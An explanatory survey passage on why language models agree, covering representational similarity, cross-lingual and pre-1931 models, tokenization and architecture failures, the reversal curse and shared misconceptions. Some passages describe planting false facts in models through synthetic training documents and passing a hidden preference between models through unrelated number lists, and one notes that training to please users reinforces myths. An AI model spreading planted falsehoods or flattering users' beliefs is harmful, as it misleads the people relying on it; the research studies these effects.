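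The models also seemed to encode questions alike and then process them differently. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer whose activations let a simple classifier predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. When a classifier trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly, it was right 66 per cent of the time, barely better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the information the classifier used, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers changed, depending on the test. Models may therefore share information about whether an answer is right without using it much.

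Usama and Chang found that untrained models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones, and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, compared with 0.435. From this, the researchers infer that much of the similarity comes from the common transformer design, and that training makes models less alike. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so similarity that comes from the design can't be evidence that models have learned the truth.

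These figures call for some caution, because Usama and Chang did not calibrate their CKA scores for width, and 800 problems are few for models with thousands of dimensions. Neighbour overlap is much less affected by this problem, and it supports the results for difficulty and for untrained models. But the trained models' average of 0.612 is hard to reconcile with the scores of 0.83 to 0.90 in the comparison by difficulty. Likewise, the paper reports 0.274 for layers after the decision but 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. The result for untrained models also depends on the measure used. Shang and colleagues found almost no similarity between untrained networks when they compared the directions from one input to another.

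### What "reality" adds

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring claims about reality from similar activations. They accept that engineers can usefully call any internal encoding a representation. In philosophy, however, a representation must be about something in particular and must be capable of being wrong. Similarity between two models does not show what their activations are about or whether they are right.

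They illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents dogs, the system is wrong about the horse. But the state could equally represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and then there is no error. Correlations between inputs and states fit both interpretations. If two models both respond to the horse as they do to dogs, their representations will match, but the match won't show whether they are mistaken.

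One influential answer is that a state's content depends on its function. On this view, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs, and responding to a horse is an error because the state then fails to perform that function. Some versions derive these functions from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can also acquire functions through learning and feedback. To apply it, researchers would have to find out how a model uses its internal states, as well as whether another model has similar ones.

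This approach makes the training objective important. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote, so an internal state that helps it predict a common falsehood serves that objective. Training on checked answers gives feedback more closely tied to the facts.

Landau and Keren allow a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Huh and colleagues come close to this reading when they say that an "event" need only mean a label that connects observations. But they also compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth over time. Landau and Keren argue that similar activations can't support a claim that strong.

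On the modest reading, the world has shaped what models have in common, but this reading does not distinguish the world's influence from that of the people who describe it.

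## Experiments that separate the world from shared training data

To separate the influence of the world from that of the people who describe it, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. They need a different comparison depending on what the models' training data have in common. Two models may have learned from the same documents, from a shared source but with no documents in common (such as one photo collection or the English-language web), or from different sources that describe the same world, such as English and Chinese books on chemistry.

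| Researchers vary | They hold fixed | The comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| How many documents two models have in common | The source | The effect of shared documents |
| The source, with no documents in common | The world described | The effect of a shared source |
| The facts that the documents state | The source and style | Whether answers follow the documents or the world |

The last comparison comes closest to showing how the models would have answered if the truth had been different. The melting point of gold is fixed, but anyone can write training documents in which gold melts at 900 °C.

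### Controlled overlap in data and labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, directly varied the overlap between models' training data. They trained small image classifiers, autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it) and language models in pairs of the same design. The two training sets in a pair were the same size and shared a chosen fraction of their items, from none to all. They then used CKA to compare the models' representations, both on material like the training data and on unfamiliar material. For language models trained on Shakespeare or on children's stories, the unfamiliar material was Wikipedia text.

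CKA rose steadily with the overlap for nearly every kind of model, on both familiar and unfamiliar material. Some autoencoders were exceptions, perhaps because they were too small to learn much.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many image categories or text collections the two models shared, which changed both the models' tasks and their data. CKA again generally rose with the overlap, but on familiar images from two of the harder collections, classifiers that shared fewer categories were more alike.

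One experiment separated the task from the data by training pairs of models on the same pictures and varying how much their labels overlapped. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned shape, digit and colour. CKA tended to rise with the overlap in labels, so shared data cannot be the only cause of similarity.

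The number of categories also rose from about ten to 800, so the models with the most overlap had to encode much more of each picture, which alone might have made them alike. Comparing two models that both learned only the shape would have helped separate the explanations.

Li and colleagues also calculated mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the CKA score from the overlap. It was 0.360 when they varied the data, 0.566 when they varied the labels and 0.747 when they varied both. These figures measure how closely similarity followed overlap, not how much similarity increased. The figure for labels comes from one classifier design and one set of artificial pictures, so it doesn't establish that tasks matter more than data.

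Even when two training sets share no examples, they can come from the same collection. If nearly all the ships in that collection are on blue water, the same will be true of two random halves of it, and both models can learn to treat blue as a sign of a ship. Likewise, two random halves of the web will each contain about half the pages that repeat a popular error. Similarity between models trained on separate halves may come from the world or from the way people compiled the collection, and splitting the collection further cannot show which.

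### Planted falsehoods

The experiments with contradictory documents in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* changed what the training text states. In the main experiment, small models were trained on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were either scattered or produced by one false rule for each type of problem. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every error that could have been generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

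| Parameters | Scattered errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The smallest models scored low because they had not learned the arithmetic well and gave some probability to errors that never appeared in training, not because they preferred falsehoods. Only the largest model in the table favoured the truth, and only over scattered errors. The same contrast appeared in further runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models also did not favour true Wikipedia paragraphs over versions with one consistent set of substitutions, such as replacing every mention of France with Japan.

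One explanation is that training favours the most compressible account, the one that takes the least information to store. A single rule generates all the correct answers, while scattered errors have to be memorized one by one. The paper tested this with false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If compressibility determined which answer a model preferred, the correct answer's share of the probability should have risen as the false rules became more complicated. In the 86-million-parameter models, it instead fell from 55.6 per cent with one constant to 51.3 per cent with 64. The paper therefore withdraws its earlier claim to have shown that compression is the mechanism.

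Whether the model could predict the error seemed to matter more. In one version, a digit in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared in the text. Models with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 43.4 per cent of the probability in this version, compared with 54.9 per cent when the error was random. This may reflect lower confidence rather than a preference for the false answer, because the correct answer was still more probable than the particular error in the text. The experiments therefore don't show that models prefer truth in general, or that they prefer the most compressible account.

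These experiments suggest when agreement will be informative. Suppose two of the 86-million-parameter models each draw an answer at random from their probabilities. If the errors are scattered, the models seldom draw the same one, so an answer they agree on will be right roughly 90 per cent of the time, compared with only about half the time if the errors follow one false rule.

Larger models also learn planted falsehoods. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the planted answer to direct questions 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. A panel of these models would usually have agreed unanimously on the wrong answer. But in a game that depended on the same facts, the models made choices based on the planted answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched truthful training.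 Models that agree on an answer when asked may therefore not use it when they make decisions.

Models learn falsehoods more easily if they are plausible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained existing models on between 500 and 40,000 synthetic documents about each false fact. About 10,000 documents were enough to instill the more plausible ones, while more documents helped with the most outrageous. What a model has already learned seems to give it some protection against errors that plainly conflict with it, but less against popular misconceptions, which tend to be plausible.

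### Different languages

Models trained on different languages draw on more separate sources than models trained on two halves of one collection. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language. They gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and used CKA to measure how similar the models' last-layer representations were. Small models of nine languages, built to a common design, had an average CKA of 0.78, which fell to 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that translations no longer matched. For five models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups, the average was 0.71, and 0.18 after shuffling. Shuffling changes only how the sentences are paired, so a common design does not explain the gap.

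CKA rose as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use another's internal states. They took the English model's state for one country, rotated it to fit the German model's coordinates, and substituted it for the German model's state for a second country. In 85 per cent of cases, this made the German model give a higher probability to the first country's capital, compared with about 50 per cent for a random state. Success ranged from 66 to 85 per cent across the five target languages they tried. This is stronger evidence than a similar arrangement of vectors, but any rise in probability counted as a success, even if the model would still have named the second country's capital.

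The languages were not completely separate sources. Pairs with similar grammar were more alike, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, so some of the similarity probably comes from language itself. Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1 per cent English in the other languages' main training sets, but their check only identified the language of a text, so it couldn't detect translations from English. If people have translated the claim about the Great Wall into all nine languages, all nine models may have learned it.

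*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains why translations have similar representations by treating text as the product of a hierarchy of rules, in which languages share the higher-level rules and differ in the lower-level ones. On this account, models can converge on the shared rules whether or not those rules correspond to facts, and the shared rules could include a myth common to two languages.

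### Different periods

Old text provides another source. A "vintage" language model learns only from text written before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with a cutoff at the end of 1930. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same name, reports that it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several others with cutoffs from 1875 to 1913. All of them predict text written after their cutoff less well than earlier text, as they should if little later writing has leaked into their training.

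Comparing models trained on text from different periods can expose an error that was once widely shared. From the 1920s until 1956, for instance, biologists generally believed that humans had 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Models trained on text from the 1940s would probably agree on 48, no matter how many there were, and a model trained on modern text would disagree with them.

Agreement between periods is less informative when later writers repeated earlier ones, as they did about the Great Wall. Disagreement can also have trivial causes. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that models trained mainly on modern text could do worse than chance at recognizing authentic period answers, which were long enough for their style to affect their probability. Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on the test's knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7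 Flash scored 98.2. Many disagreements between two such models would reflect talkie's weakness rather than its period.

### Photographs and other measurements

Comparing vision models with language models reduces the overlap in training text. Shang and colleagues compared the directions between concepts and found an average similarity of 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models, and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model.

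The 0.49 suggests that the models learned some common structure from different kinds of data. But their data were not completely separate, because some of the vision models, including CLIP and SigLIP, learned from pictures paired with text, and others from labels people chose.

Even a model trained only on pictures learns from what people chose to photograph or draw. Vikings wear horned helmets in popular pictures and writing, although archaeologists have found no evidence that real Vikings wore them in battle. An image model and a language model could both learn this association without sharing any training documents. Comparing text and image models therefore controls well for shared wording but poorly for shared culture.

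More data can also make models' representations more similar without making them more truthful. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that representations of common words were more similar across language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors) than representations of rare words. They argue that more examples reduce the random error in each model's representation. This would happen whether the models were learning about the world or about the habits of writers. They also note that researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge towards.

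Data from scientific instruments is less subject to popular taste. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposed astronomy as a test because different observations of a galaxy have the same physical cause. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues followed this up with 36 models in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026). They matched Subaru telescope images with spectra or other telescopes' images of the same objects. In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer placed the same objects close together more often than chance would explain.

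Duraphe and colleagues then tried to predict redshift, the stretching of light that indicates how far away a galaxy is. Within one survey, a linear predictor explained half of the variation on average. When they applied it unchanged to the other survey's images of the same galaxies, it always did worse than guessing the average redshift. This can happen even when two representations have the same neighbours, because redshift may increase in a different direction in each. Most of the agreement about neighbours remained after the researchers removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it must largely have reflected something else.

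The image comparisons gave both telescopes' pictures to the same model. They therefore tested a change of instrument, not a change of training data.

Simulations could provide a better test, because researchers know the rules of a simulated world and can produce as much separate data about it as they like. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different image encoders to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments. The networks with transformer encoders became more alike as they trained, but one with an older type of encoder, ResNet, remained different. Sharing an environment was not enough to make the networks match. The ResNet network was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may have remained different because it learned less.

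### Useful patterns that mean nothing to people

Models can also agree because they have found a real pattern in the data that has little to do with what the user wants to know. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took photographs in ten categories, altered each one very slightly so that a classifier assigned it a randomly chosen category, and relabelled it with that category. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog.

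Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It must have learned from faint patterns that the alterations added and that also occur in real photographs of cats. People can't see or make sense of these patterns. Separately trained classifiers pick up many of the same ones, which helps to explain why an alteration that fools one classifier often fools others.

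Language models could do something similar with exam questions. If test writers tend to make the correct option the longest, a model can learn to favour long options. Five models that choose option B for its length agree because of a real pattern in exams. They may often be right, but their agreement is not evidence about the subject of the question.

### Descent through model-written text

A model that learns from another model's outputs can inherit its errors, even without deliberate distillation. Suppose one model writes a false claim on a web page, a second developer collects the page, and the second model learns the claim. The two models then agree, but the second model's only basis for the claim is the first model's output. *Believe It or Not* shows that models can learn false facts from documents written by another language model, in this case usually Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

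Traits can even pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the same original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same original model. Filtering out false statements may therefore not be enough to keep related models independent.

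The best evidence that models share a source of training text is a match on something arbitrary, which neither the facts nor the question can explain. Examples include the almost identical wrong answers from the Google and Writer models, and DeepSeek's V3 often claiming to be ChatGPT in late 2024. Such matches don't establish how the text reached a model. A model may have learned from a rival directly or from web pages that quoted it, and two models with the same errors may both have copied a third.

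Because talkie was pretrained on text from before 1931, which contains nothing written by a language model, it cannot have learned from another model's output during pretraining. When a current model is trained on the recent web, outsiders usually can't trace which model's text it learned from.

### What remains mixed in current models

The models trained from scratch on planted errors had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the single-language models about 1.5 billion. Such experiments are hard to repeat at the scale of current models because there is too little independent text. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than a fiftieth of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Splitting the web at random would provide much more text, but both halves would come from the same source.

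Most of the comparisons across sources also measured representations rather than answers. No published experiment appears to have trained two models of current size on separate sources and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer to questions with known answers. Such an experiment would also need to post-train the models separately, because similar examples and preferences could make them alike again. So nobody knows how much of the agreement among today's leading models would remain if they had learned about the world from different sources.

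## Failures shared through tokenization and architecture

Even if developers trained their models on separate text, the models might still make some of the same mistakes, because nearly all of them are transformers that read text as tokens. To trace a mistake to this shared design, researchers have to change the tokenizer or the architecture while keeping the training data fixed, which is the reverse of the experiments above. If the mistake disappears, the design was at least part of the cause.

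### How tokens hide letters and digits

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rarer words consist of several. Each token has an ID number, and the model first looks up a vector for that number.

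Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw", with ID 4021, and "berry", with ID 877. Counting the r's means adding one from the first piece to two from the second, but the model receives only the IDs, which contain no letters. It can count correctly only if it learned each token's spelling in training, and ordinary text seldom spells words out. Small models often fail to learn these spellings. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models of about 7 billion parameters because models of around 3 billion did not spell single tokens accurately enough to study.

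*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer. But all of these splits hide individual letters from the model, so models with different tokenizers can still fail on the same question.

In 2024, leading chatbots often answered that "strawberry" has two r's. They process text as tokens rather than individual letters, which explains why they got it wrong but not why they agreed on two. That number may have come from their training text, because people who ask about the spelling usually want to know whether "berry" has one r or two. If so, shared training data explains why the models gave the same wrong answer.

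Several models also said in 2024 that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A tokenizer may split the first number into "9", "." and "11", and the second into "9", "." and "9". The first two tokens are the same, which leaves the whole numbers 11 and 9, and 11 is larger. To answer correctly, a model has to treat the digits after the point as tenths and hundredths, so that 9.9 equals 9.90. Here too, the training data may be part of the cause, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and section 9.11 of a manual comes after section 9.9. A tokenizer that kept every digit separate would remove the token "11", but the training text would still contain those version numbers.

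### Letter counting since 2024

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats the strawberry mistake as a past problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found in November 2025 that the most advanced models answered the original question correctly but could still fail on slight variations, such as misspelled or made-up words. Its examples, from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, were a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't give a failure rate, and newer models may do better. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, the models' agreement on "three" shows little about whether they can count letters.

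A model can get around its tokenizer by spelling the word out as "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, because each letter then becomes its own token. This helps but isn't foolproof. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints a model's reasoning about "strawberrry", with an extra r. The model listed all eleven letters and correctly counted four r's. While rechecking the count several times, it spelled "strawberry" correctly but wrongly wrote that it has two r's. Running code is safer for models that can do it, because a one-line program counts the characters directly and the model only has to copy the word into it.

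### The same data without the tokens

Byte-level models receive text as bytes, one for each English letter, so their input includes the spelling of every word. Researchers often compare them with token-based models on *CUTE* (2024), which tests spelling and edits such as swapping two letters. Token-based models could often spell their tokens but were much worse at editing letters than at editing whole words. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports that a byte-level model beat two Llama 3 models on this test by more than 25 percentage points, including one trained on the same data as the byte-level model.

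Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained small models from scratch on the same English text, then gave them 500 practice examples of each CUTE task. The models practised either on these tasks alone or on a general mix in which the tasks made up 1 per cent.

| Model size and practice | Byte-level | Ordinary tokens |
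|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, CUTE tasks only | 94.0% | 35.5% |
| 12 layers, general mix | 31.2% | 23.1% |
| 24 layers, CUTE tasks only | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| 24 layers, general mix | 55.8% | 33.1% |

The ordinary 12-layer model did slightly better than the byte-level one on general language tests, so it was not simply a worse model. Both models were trained on the same data, so the form of the input must account for much of the gap.

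Reading text as bytes was not enough on its own, however. To save computation, many byte-level models group the bytes into words for most of their layers. When Edman and Fraser did this in ten of a model's 12 layers, it scored 0 per cent even after training only on CUTE tasks. The score rose to 64 per cent when those layers applied attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, to bytes instead of words. With 24 layers, every byte-level design they tried scored above 87 per cent after the same training.

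Training data can also fix much of the problem caused by tokenization. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting an existing model, Olmo 3, from tokens to bytes. Olmo 3 scored 56.9 per cent on the CUTE test. According to Edman and Fraser, the version that kept its tokens reached 72.9 per cent after more training on a new mix of data, which included exercises like those in the test. The converted model, trained on the same mix, scored 78.6 per cent. The new data therefore added 16 points, and the conversion added fewer than six. Bytes don't help with every task. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model was better than an ordinary one at spelling words and deleting letters but slightly worse at inserting them.

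A developer can therefore keep the usual tokenizer and still remove most of a failure it causes. Models that share a design weakness will stop agreeing on the resulting errors once only some developers train against it.

### What a transformer can't do reliably in one pass

Some tasks would be hard for a transformer even if it received every character separately. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it writes, so each pass has the same number of successive steps whether the problem is short or long.

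The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1011 has three, so the answer is yes. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so a model has to use every digit, however long the string is.

Attention makes this difficult because it takes a weighted average over positions. Each position i gets a score sᵢ, and its weight in a string of n digits is

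weight of i = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

If every attention score lies between −B and B, no attention weight over a string of n digits can exceed e^(2B)/n. Changing one digit therefore changes the weighted average by at most a constant divided by n, and a fixed number of layers can enlarge that change only by a fixed factor. Changing one digit also reverses the parity, so two long strings with opposite answers can produce almost the same output. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves that such a model's predictions for parity must approach chance as strings get longer. It also proves that if each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, no transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length.

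The result for ordinary attention restricts how confident the model can be, and it depends on the layers not magnifying small differences without limit. Chiang and Cholak (2022) later built a transformer by hand that gets parity right at every length, but training seldom finds such a solution. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on short strings and tested them on much longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read one digit at a time and carry a summary forward, still got parity right. Transformers trained on the same task did little better than chance, which suggests that the difference comes from architecture.

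Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. For 1011, a model can write the running answer after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next digit, and the model makes a fresh pass for each word. Total computation now grows with the length of the string, so a limit on a single pass no longer applies to the whole task.

This limit can't explain the "strawberry" mistake, because the word is far too short for the limit to matter. The limit makes all the models unreliable on the same long strings, but it doesn't favor a particular answer. Whether the models agree on those strings depends on something else, such as a shared tendency to default to "even".

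### The reversal curse

Language models can also learn a fact in only one direction. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", a model may complete that sentence correctly but fail to name Mary Stone's husband. Researchers call this the reversal curse. It affects facts stored in a model's weights, but strong models can often reverse a fact that appears in the prompt.

The training objective is a plausible cause. Next-token prediction on the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" trains the model to produce "Mary Stone" after "Tom Smith's wife is", but not to produce "Tom Smith" from "Mary Stone". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only on forward facts, the correct reverse answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

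Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, changed the training objective but kept the usual left-to-right transformer. They preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to fill in the gaps. Accuracy on reversed facts was near zero with ordinary training. Hiding words raised it to 99.5 per cent for simple artificial facts, 45 per cent for invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent for comparisons between nonsense words. When they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero on all three.

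But architecture matters too. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) kept the objective fixed and changed only how the network encodes token positions. Their one-layer models learned to restore hidden tokens in pairs that always appeared in the same order. On ten-token sequences, all the models were at least 98 per cent accurate in that order, but their accuracy varied greatly when the order was reversed.

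| Position encoding | Accuracy in reversed order |
|---|---|
| Learned vector for each absolute position | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates vectors according to relative position | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance | 99.8% |

Absolute encoding mixes a token's position into the information the token passes on, so what the model learns about a token in one place may not apply in another. The other two methods affect only how much attention each token gets. A comparable model trained on next-token prediction scored zero in reversed order.

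The form of the input also affects whether a model can reverse a fact. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers with an ordinary prediction objective on many facts stated in both directions, then tested whether the models could reverse new ones. When each person was a single symbol, the models usually ranked the right answer first or close to it. The same approach failed when people had two-token names that overlapped, as real names do. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers struggle to connect a person in the input with the same person in the output.

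The experiments suggest that the training objective and the architecture both contribute to the failure. Next-token prediction doesn't directly train the reverse direction, and the network's design and the form of its input determine how much carries over anyway. Most leading models share all three, so they will probably fail on many of the same facts when the web states them in only one direction. This would raise their error correlation but not necessarily their error agreement, because models that can't recall Mary Stone's husband may each name a different man.

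### Agreement about random strings

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, a paper mainly about voting among models, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree on questions that have no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each to several models, and told the models to choose A, B, C or D.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance in the same way as error consistency. It compares how often two models choose the same letter with how often they would do so by chance, given how often each model uses each letter. Several pairs agreed noticeably more often than expected, and the highest kappa was 0.35. At that kappa, two models that each used the four letters equally often would match on about 51 per cent of the strings, instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance. The pattern across pairs was similar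 whether the models always gave their most likely answer or sampled at random.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues infer that shared factual knowledge can't be the only reason models agree, which seems right. They also attribute the agreement to similar architectures and inductive biases (tendencies to learn some patterns rather than others from the same data). The test doesn't establish this, because the models had already been trained and could have learned shared habits from similar text.

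A fixed preference for one letter is not enough to explain the result. If two models each chose A 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three letters 10 per cent of the time, they would match on 52 per cent of strings by chance, but their kappa would be zero. The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways. For instance, both might tend to choose B when the string contains a B. They could have learned this from ordinary text, where a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again, or from practice on multiple-choice questions during post-training.

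Usama and Chang found that untrained networks have similar representations. This makes it plausible that architecture had some influence on these choices, but it doesn't show what produced them. Researchers could find out by training two architectures on the same text, and one architecture on two different bodies of text, then giving all the models the same strings. Labelling the options with symbols that never occur in the strings would also show whether the models were copying their answers from the strings.

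### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users found that several chatbots insisted there was a seahorse emoji, although none exists, and failed to produce it. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said the emoji existed, printed a unicorn, corrected itself and printed a wave. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes similar behavior from ChatGPT.

The false claim probably has a human source, since many people also remember such an emoji. The programmer Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have learned the belief from people, or that models and people may both have inferred it from the many other sea creatures that have emoji. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

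The unicorn needs a different explanation, and *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes one from Brian Huang. To choose its next token, a model compares its final internal vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. When the model is about to print a fish emoji, its internal vector combines "fish" with "emoji" and closely matches an entry in the vocabulary. A vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji" has no close match, so the model prints a nearby entry instead. The model then continues from text that includes the wrong emoji, which would explain the corrections that follow.

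Asking only whether the emoji exists separates the two failures, because a model can answer "yes" or "no" without printing an emoji. A wrong "yes" comes from the false claim, and a new tokenizer would not fix it if the training text still contained that claim. The gap in the vocabulary affects the output only when a model tries to print the emoji.

The usual design doesn't force models to make the false claim. According to heise online, Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, and Futurism got a correct answer from Google's AI Mode. Gemini and Meta AI could also refer to a blog post about the phenomenon, so they may have had a correction that ChatGPT lacked.

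A panel of the models that failed would all have agreed that the emoji exists. If a user had asked them to print it, they would have revealed the mistake by printing unicorns and waves instead.

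## Agreement on misconceptions and majority views

People write down many mistaken beliefs, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns to predict the mistakes too. Suppose 60 per cent of the documents about cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis and the rest say it doesn't. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives the false answer a probability of 0.6, and if it always prints its most probable answer, it will give the false one every time. Five developers who collect different samples of the same web will find about the same proportions, so their models can all give the false answer even though 40 per cent of the documents contradict it.

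A real model's next word depends on the kind of document that comes before it, as well as on overall frequencies. A model has often learned both a myth and its correction, and is more likely to produce the correction after text in the style of a medical reference work and the myth after text in the style of a chain email. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 statements such as "Handwriting reveals our personality traits". They also had a model write passages attacking and defending each statement, then asked about each statement again with one of the passages attached. With the attacks attached, three of the models accepted none of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 8 per cent. With the defences attached, Llama 3.3 accepted 65 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51, GPT-4o 41 and Llama 4 only 4.

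Post-training affects whether a plain question gets the myth or the correction. If developers train a model on examples that correct well-known myths, the correction becomes its usual answer. But if the people who compare answers believe a myth, they will prefer the answer that repeats it, and training on their preferences will reinforce it. Training a model to please users can do the same. Koopman and Zuccon found that the models generally accepted the most myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the statement.

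### TruthfulQA and what became of it

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced TruthfulQA, the best-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is very likely to occur in the kind of text the model learned from. Their 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set of questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

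An answer counted as truthful if it made no false statement, so "No comment" was acceptable. With the most helpful prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, and a person with internet access on 94 per cent. The other 42 per cent of GPT-3's answers were false but informative, the kind most likely to mislead someone.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models therefore got some of their credit for answers that were true but uninformative. This can't fully explain the trend, because larger models also did worse on a test that compared the probabilities they assigned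 to ready-made true and false answers.

Odd wording could also have confused the models. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3 although the questions had not been chosen to make it fail, which suggests that the two families had learned some of the same misconceptions. Lin and colleagues did not count how often the two families gave the same false answer.

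*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 newer models on professional translations of the questions, and its results challenge the earlier finding that larger models give more false answers. Lin and colleagues had predicted that increasing size alone would not improve truthfulness much but that fine-tuning would, so post-training is a plausible reason for the change.

*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or outdated, and that the model originally used to grade answers has been withdrawn. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned the expected answers. A high score now shows that a model can correct these particular misconceptions, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles misconceptions that no well-known test covers.

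### Do different companies' models believe the same myths?

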